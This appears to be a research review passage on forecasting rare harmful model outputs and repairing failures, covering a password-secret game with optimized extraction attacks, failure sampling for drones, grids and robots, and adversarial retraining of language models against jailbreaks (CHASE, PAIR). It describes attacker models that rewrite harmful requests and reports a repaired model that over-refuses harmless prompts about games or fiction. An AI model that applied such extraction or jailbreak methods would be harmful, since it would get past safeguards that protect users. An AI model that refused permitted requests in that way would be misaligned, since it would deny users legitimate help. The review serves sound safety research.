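A forecast from test prompts can miss a rare kind of prompt that is much more likely to elicit harm. In the worked example, the line predicts that the worst of 100,000 deployment prompts has a 1.7% chance of eliciting harm. If one prompt in 10,000 belonged to an unusual kind that elicits harm half the time, a test of 1,000 prompts would have a 90% chance of containing none of them, and the forecast would then be unchanged. The deployment would contain about ten of them, and the chance of at least one harmful answer would be above 99% instead of 12%.

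Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse this weakness. For the highest score in a deployment, they split the forecast's error approximately into three parts:

$$\text{forecast} - \text{truth} \approx T + C - G .$$

$T$ is sampling noise in the top test scores. Its distribution is the same for every model up to scale, and with ten scores it makes forecasts somewhat too high on average. $C$ is the error from a tail that isn't straight. If scores level off in the tail, the forecast is too high, and if they accelerate, it is too low. $G$ is never negative and appears when the deployment includes a rare, risky kind of prompt that the test happened to miss.

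The problem occurs with prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of recorded conversations, and scored each by the probability that the answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tried, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. For one set of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

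A better formula can't solve this in general. If the scores of common prompts carry little information about those of rare ones, nobody can predict the rare scores from the common ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. They fine-tune it, which means training it further, so that its highest scores fall where the forecast puts them:

1. Take a large set of prompts and split it at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment.
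2. Fit the line to the top scores in the test set and extend it.
3. Measure how far the highest deployment scores are from the line.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce this error, then split the prompts again.

Training like this could make the model predictable by making it worse. In one trial with a fixed split and no safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a harmful answer rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. In the main experiments, each score therefore influenced training only when the change would lower that score.

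They tested this on a game in which a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, must keep a password secret. About one prompt in 300 was an attack written by an optimizer, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained no attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords not used in training, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, which means the typical error fell by a factor of nearly 8. Correcting the forecast afterwards without changing the model, or training the model only to leak less, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

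Both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. A developer who only wanted a safer model could therefore have trained against leaks directly. Because the score covered only the first token of the reply, the model might have learned to leak the password later in the reply instead. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this with 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger, 4-billion-parameter model. The untrained version leaked the password in 388 replies, and the trained versions leaked it in none.

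The gains were smaller elsewhere. In a grid world where an agent must avoid rare traps, the squared error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as with ordinary training for higher reward. Adding a correction to the forecast raised these factors to 52 and 26, respectively. On the WildChat prompts, the first attempts ruined the models' replies. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, which left the typical error at more than half its original size. It improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts.

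The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. Training also needs scores for a simulated deployment, so it saves work mainly when a developer must make many forecasts from small tests.

The results answer only part of the objection about missing kinds of prompt. In the password game, the small test set lacked the optimized attacks, but the training data contained them, and the final check used new passwords with the same kinds of attack. In another run, the test sets contained only the mildest kind of prompt, and the deployments contained only the other kinds. Training still reduced the squared error by a factor of about 59, but the training data again included examples from the deployment. If users invent a kind of attack that is in neither the test nor the training data, these experiments give no reason to expect its scores to fall on the line.

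## Repairing a system from one counterexample or from many

Schwarzer and Niekum retrained language models to make their failures easier to forecast. More often, engineers change a system to remove its failures. They search for failures, change the system to handle the ones they found, and search again, because the change may have caused new failures.

### How a repair moves the failure

A drone leans into a crosswind by a fixed amount $\theta$, which the designer chooses. The wind $x$ is standard normal, with positive values for wind from the right, and the drone leaves its course if $|x - \theta| \ge 3$. The designer starts with $\theta = -0.5$, so the drone fails in winds of 2.5 or more from the right and 3.5 or more from the left. Its failure probability is 0.64%, and 96% of the failures happen in wind from the right.

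A search returns one counterexample, a wind of $x = 2.7$. The setting that handles this wind with the largest margin is $\theta = 2.7$. With this setting, the drone passes a test set containing only that counterexample, but it now fails whenever $x \le -0.3$, which is 38% of the time. Suppose the next search finds a failure at $x = -2$. Repairing the drone for this wind alone gives $\theta = -2$, and the drone fails again at $x = 2.7$.

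| Repair | $\theta$ | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 0.64% |
| Most room to spare at $x = 2.7$ | 2.7 | 38% |
| Most room to spare at $x = -2$ | −2 | 16% |
| Most room to spare at both | 0.35 | 0.44% |
| Smallest change that fixes $x = 2.7$ | −0.3 | 0.40% |
| Best possible | 0 | 0.27% |

Keeping both counterexamples stops the setting from swinging back and forth. Making the smallest change that works also limits the harm a repair can do, even when it is based on a single counterexample.

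A representative sample of failures isn't enough by itself to repair the drone. Suppose the designer draws a thousand failures from the original drone's failure distribution and picks the $\theta$ with the smallest average squared distance from those failures. Nearly all the failures are winds from the right, so $\theta$ is about 2.6, and the drone then fails 34% of the time. The sample has both failure modes in the right proportions, but it contains no ordinary winds.

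Old failures also go stale. If the designer settles on $\theta = 0.35$ and replays the thousand old failures, about 900 of them no longer occur. Yet the failure probability has fallen by less than a third, from 0.64% to 0.44%. Writing $F_{\text{old}}$ and $F_{\text{new}}$ for the failure regions before and after the repair,

$$P(F_{\text{new}}) = P(F_{\text{new}} \cap F_{\text{old}}) + P(F_{\text{new}} \setminus F_{\text{old}}) \approx 0.06\% + 0.38\% .$$

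Replaying old failures measures only the first term. The second term consists of failures the repair created, which the designer can find only by searching again.

### Sampling failures and designs in turn

Dawson and Fan build the second search into the repair. They sample failures for the current design, then sample designs that do well on those failures, and keep alternating. If $J(\theta, x)$ is the cost of a run with design $\theta$ and disturbance $x$, they draw designs from

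$$p(\theta \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \propto p_0(\theta)\, \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta, x_i)\Bigr).$$

This is their target for failures with the sign of the cost reversed. The distribution $p_0(\theta)$ expresses the designer's constraints by giving impossible or unwanted designs a low probability. The procedure is:

1. Draw a few designs from $p_0(\theta)$ and a few disturbances from $p(x)$.
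2. Move the designs with several MCMC steps towards ones that do well on the current disturbances.
3. Move the disturbances with several MCMC steps towards ones that are likely and do a lot of damage to the new designs.
4. Increase the weight of the cost in both targets and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, between 10 and 100 in the experiments, return the best design and the latest failures.

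The growing weight in step 4 is the tempering schedule described earlier. In a repair loop, it also exposes designs to mild disturbances first and severe ones later.

Step 3 could hide failures because the pseudocode scores each disturbance by the lowest cost that any current design achieves on it. If the current designs for the drone were $\theta = -2$ and $\theta = 2.7$, a wind of 2.7 would count as harmless because the second design handles it, even though the first fails. This matters little if the designs are close together. The later method, *RADIUM*, averages over the designs instead.

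### The 2023 comparison

Dawson and Fan compared their method with two others. Random-scenario training, also called domain randomization, minimizes a design's average cost over random disturbances. Alternating gradient search takes local steps to improve a set of designs and a set of failures in turn. All methods used the same number of samples and kept the same number of designs and failures, five or ten of each in these problems. As before, the test compared the costs of these predicted failures with the costs in 10⁵ random runs of the final design.

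One problem was the drone formation in uncertain wind described earlier. In another, an operator sets the output of power stations so that the grid stays within its limits when transmission lines fail. In both, the results of random-scenario training and gradient search wrongly indicated that every predicted failure had been repaired. The random tests showed a long tail of severe failures that neither method had predicted.

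The size of the grid may be one reason. The larger grid has 80 lines, and each has a 5% chance of failing. Any particular pair fails together in one run out of 400, so a set of ten random scenarios has a 2.5% chance of including that pair. A design can pass all ten scenarios and still fail for many of the 3,160 possible pairs.

In a third problem, where robots search an area for others that are hiding, gradient search did predict useful failures, but random-scenario training didn't. Only the sampling method predicted the worst costs accurately in all three problems, with or without gradients. Gradients therefore don't explain its better predictions, though they usually made it converge faster.

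For the drone formation, sampling gave much better repaired designs than gradient search or random-scenario training. On the power grid, its designs cost more to run in good conditions but had far fewer very bad outcomes. In the search problem, its designs were slightly better than those from gradient search and no better than those from random-scenario training.

Random-scenario training also sometimes reached a lower average cost than the sampling method. Dawson and Fan think this is because it optimises against easier cases. The result is unsurprising, since random-scenario training minimises average cost, and a designer who cares mainly about everyday performance might reasonably prefer that method. Dawson and Fan suggest combining sampled failures with random cases, which would also prevent the mistake of setting the drone's $\theta$ to 2.6.

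All the methods had the same sample budget, so the sampling method's better designs didn't come from running more simulations. But this doesn't show that diverse failures were the cause. The sampling method also samples the designs, while the methods it was compared with optimize them by gradient descent, so it could have produced better designs even with the same failures.

### With and without a camera

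In *RADIUM*, the repair starts from an existing policy $\theta_0$ and stays close to it:

$$p(\theta \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \propto p_0(\theta; \theta_0)\, \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl[J(\theta, x_i) - J^*\bigr]_+\Bigr).$$

The threshold $J^*$ and the bracket work as they do in the method's target for failures, so a policy that already handles a disturbance safely gains little from a wider safety margin. For the drone, this favours a small change to $\theta$ over the jump to 2.7.

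Dawson and colleagues tested the method in 12 simulated environments, including driving, flying between obstacles and grasping a mug. They measured each repaired policy on 1,000 random disturbances and averaged the results over four random seeds. All methods had the same number of simulations for finding and repairing failures, except a baseline that trained on a fixed set of random cases.

Alternating gradient search beat black-box search only in tasks without a camera. In those tasks, sampling was the best of the gradient-based methods and the best of the gradient-free ones. With a camera in the loop, both versions of sampling still reached low failure rates, and the gradient-based version did better on some tasks.

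Computing gradients also takes more time when the simulator has to render images. A run with gradients took 2.5 times as long as one without them on the highway, 3 times as long at an intersection and about 4.5 times as long for the flying drone. Both versions were given the same number of simulations. If they had been given the same amount of time instead, the gradient-free version could have run several times as many, which might have closed the gap or reversed it.

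A repaired policy that passes all 1,000 random cases may still have a failure probability of about 0.3%, by the rule for runs without failures. The sampling method also chose the repaired policy differently from the methods it was compared with, as in the 2023 experiments, so the comparison does not show how much the diverse failures themselves helped.

Dawson and colleagues also state a theorem about the policies that the alternation produces in the long run. It covers the case of one policy and one failure at a time, and its formula favours policies that avoid failure. The proof assumes that a single joint distribution of $\theta$ and $x$ has both sampling rules as its conditional distributions. The ratio of the two rules would then have to split into a factor that depends only on $\theta$ and a factor that depends only on $x$. With the simplified threshold used in the proof, the ratio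 contains

$$e^{J^* - J(\theta, x)},$$

which splits in this way only if $J(\theta, x) = a(\theta) + b(x)$. With such a cost, a repair that removed one failure could never create another, and there would be no need to search again. The formula therefore doesn't hold in general for the problems that the method is meant to solve. This objection doesn't affect the experiments.

They also repaired a driving policy for a physical one-tenth-scale car that had to overtake other cars using a depth camera. In 20 trials with random disturbances, the original policy failed five times (25%) and the repaired one once (5%), which they report as a fivefold improvement. If both policies were equally good, a difference at least this large in favour of the repaired one would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The simulations give firmer evidence, with failure rates over 1,000 runs of 4.4% for the original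 policy and 0.6% for the repaired one.

Given its five failures in 20 trials, the original policy was probably much less safe on the real car than in simulation. If its true failure rate were 4.4%, five or more failures would occur in only about one in 700 such sets of trials. The trials compared a repaired policy with an unrepaired one, so they can't show whether a repair based on a single counterexample would have worked just as well.

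### Planning around failures on the road

A system can also use sampled failures while it operates, without changing its parameters. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) built a planner for the intersection where they had earlier trained diffusion models to generate collisions. Those models took 25 seconds to generate 1,000 samples, too long for a moving car. The researchers therefore used *distillation*, training a second network to imitate in one step what the original did in 1,000, which cut the time to 0.28 seconds.

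At each time step, the planner does the following:

1. It generates 200 sequences of sensor errors that might lead to a collision from the current positions and speeds.
2. It simulates them and keeps the 40 runs that come closest to a collision.
3. It plans a path that keeps the car as far as possible from every position that the other vehicle takes in those 40 runs.
4. It carries out the first action and starts again.

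Near the intersection, where the sampler no longer works, the planner reuses its last set of failures and brakes for the most dangerous one that is still consistent with the sensor measurements.

In 130,000 simulated runs, the car had 11 collisions under the planner and 29 under the ordinary driver model it replaced. Wang and colleagues give a p-value of 0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The car missed the time limit in 85.6% of runs with the planner and 86.7% with the driver model, so the planner didn't reduce collisions by slowing the car, although a limit missed this often is a weak test of speed.

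It is unclear how much the variety of the failures contributed, because the only baseline was the driver model, which doesn't plan around possible errors. A planner that used 200 ordinary random sensor errors, or only the worst one, might also have reduced collisions.

Distillation also removed some of the variety. For vehicles from the north, the direction with the most frequent collisions, coverage of the true failures fell from 0.90 to 0.20. At the failure rates Wang and colleagues report for the distilled sampler, only about three to five of the 200 samples would be real failures for vehicles from the north, east or west, so most of the 40 runs the planner keeps would be near misses.

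The failures are also out of date, because the planner simulates what would happen if the old driver model were still in control. Avoiding them may still help, since the other vehicle's possible movements are similar whether the old model or the planner is driving. But the procedure doesn't look for collisions that the planner itself could cause.

### The same number of failures, more kinds

To find out what variety adds, a researcher has to change only which failures go into the training set, keeping their number and the training procedure fixed. *It's Not Just More Demos* (D'urso, Roy and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with simulated robot arms that learn from demonstrations. One policy passed a cube from one arm to another in 96% of attempts, but its success rate averaged 30% under 22 visual conditions with changes such as different lighting, table colours or irrelevant objects.

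None of these changes affects what the robot should do, so any change in the policy's action is a sign of trouble. D'urso and colleagues measure this change for a large pool of examples and describe each reaction by a set of numbers $r_i$. With room for $K$ examples in the training set $R$, they choose

$$\max_{|R| \le K} \; \sum_i w_i \, \max_{j \in R} A(r_i, r_j),$$

where $A$ is high if two reactions are similar and the weights $w_i$ can favour strong reactions. Suppose 90 of 100 examples provoke one reaction and 10 provoke another, with $A = 1$ within a group, $A = 0$ between groups and equal weights. Two examples from the larger group score 90, and one from each group scores 100.

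D'urso and colleagues retrained the same policy on different selections of examples. Sets of 20 to 30 chosen examples gave substantially better results than random sets of the same size and came close to much larger random sets. Choosing the examples required no trial runs of the robot, so extra trials can't explain the gain. But random examples are less varied and may also provoke weaker reactions. The researchers also compared their sets with examples chosen only for the strength of the reactions, which is a cleaner test of the effect of variety, but their main claim concerns random selection. They used three training seeds and claim no statistical significance.

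Retraining a system on more copies of a known failure may help little. *World models*, networks that predict the results of a robot's actions, often predict success where the robot would fail. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) compares two sources of failures for retraining such a model, using 140 failures from each, the same successful runs and the same number of training steps. One source was a policy's own failed attempts, and the other was successful runs that the researchers made fail by changing the actions partway through.

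After retraining on the policy's own failures, the gap between the values the model gave to successes and to failures was only 0.014, compared with 0.124 after retraining on the altered runs. In a separate test, showing the model its existing failures more often left a gap of 0.004. The held-out test cases were also altered runs, which favours retraining on altered runs. The paper also notes that the two sets differed in the type, timing and coverage of failures, and warns against concluding that a policy's own failures are useless for training.

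*RoboCoEvo* (2026) moves the robot and objects slightly in a simulator to turn one observed failure into many of the same kind. Engineers then need to collect fewer failures. The variations may make a repair of that failure mode more reliable, but they can't reveal a different mode.

A fair comparison must also count the time a method spends looking for failures. *F4R* (2026) compares two ways of training robots in simulation, giving each 50 minutes for preparation and 10 for simulated runs. The first varies the whole task broadly, and the second varies conditions around failures seen on a real robot. The second method's 50 minutes include the time needed to diagnose those failures.

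### Retraining language models on attacks

Developers usually repair a language model by training it to refuse prompts that previously got harmful answers. According to *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), researchers often test such repairs against narrow sets of attacks and rarely check whether they also work against other attacks.

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, compared two sources of attack prompts for training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist attacks. They first used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to rewrite harmful requests, without showing it any known attack, and trained Llama on the rewrites that had worked. They then repeated Llama's training with prompts from PAIR, an attack that revises a prompt after each refusal, and changed nothing else. Across five attack methods, the average harmfulness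 score fell by 43.2% with the attacker's rewrites and by 28.6% with the PAIR prompts. The PAIR-trained model resisted PAIR well but did much worse on attacks that work differently.

The comparison supports training on a broader set of attacks. Markasserithodi and colleagues go further. They credit the attacker's free exploration and reject the simpler explanation that any sufficiently diverse collection would be enough. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the alternative collection came from a single attack method. They would need a second diverse collection from another source.

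Repeating the loop made a larger difference than changing the attacks, and the reduction reached 76.0% after three rounds. Each round adds both training and new attacks on the updated model, so this figure doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the larger budget and how much from the new failures.

The repair also caused new failures. The retrained model refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it complied with only 44% of 250 harmless prompts designed to resemble harmful ones, and it refused most of those about games or fiction. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Attacks translated into less common languages became more effective on one of the two data sets, although their harmfulness score stayed low.

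*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reports a similar pattern in detectors for faked images. Training on several kinds of attack generally made the detectors more robust than training on one, with some exceptions. The added variety could not fully make up for differences between the training and test images.

Attacks can also become less varied as a repair loop runs. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), an attacker and a defender trained together, and the attacker came to use only a few ways of framing its requests. The paper suggests that this may be why the defender struggled with unfamiliar attacks. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports the same loss of variety in three training runs. The average distance between numerical representations of the attack sentences fell by 35% to 40%, while many attacks still succeeded. All three runs used the same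 25 harmful behaviours, so they aren't fully independent.

Training attacker and defender together doesn't always make attacks less varied. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) also trains the two together, and its attackers produced more varied prompts than the model they started from. This result also relies on distances between sentence representations, which may not reflect differences in strategy.
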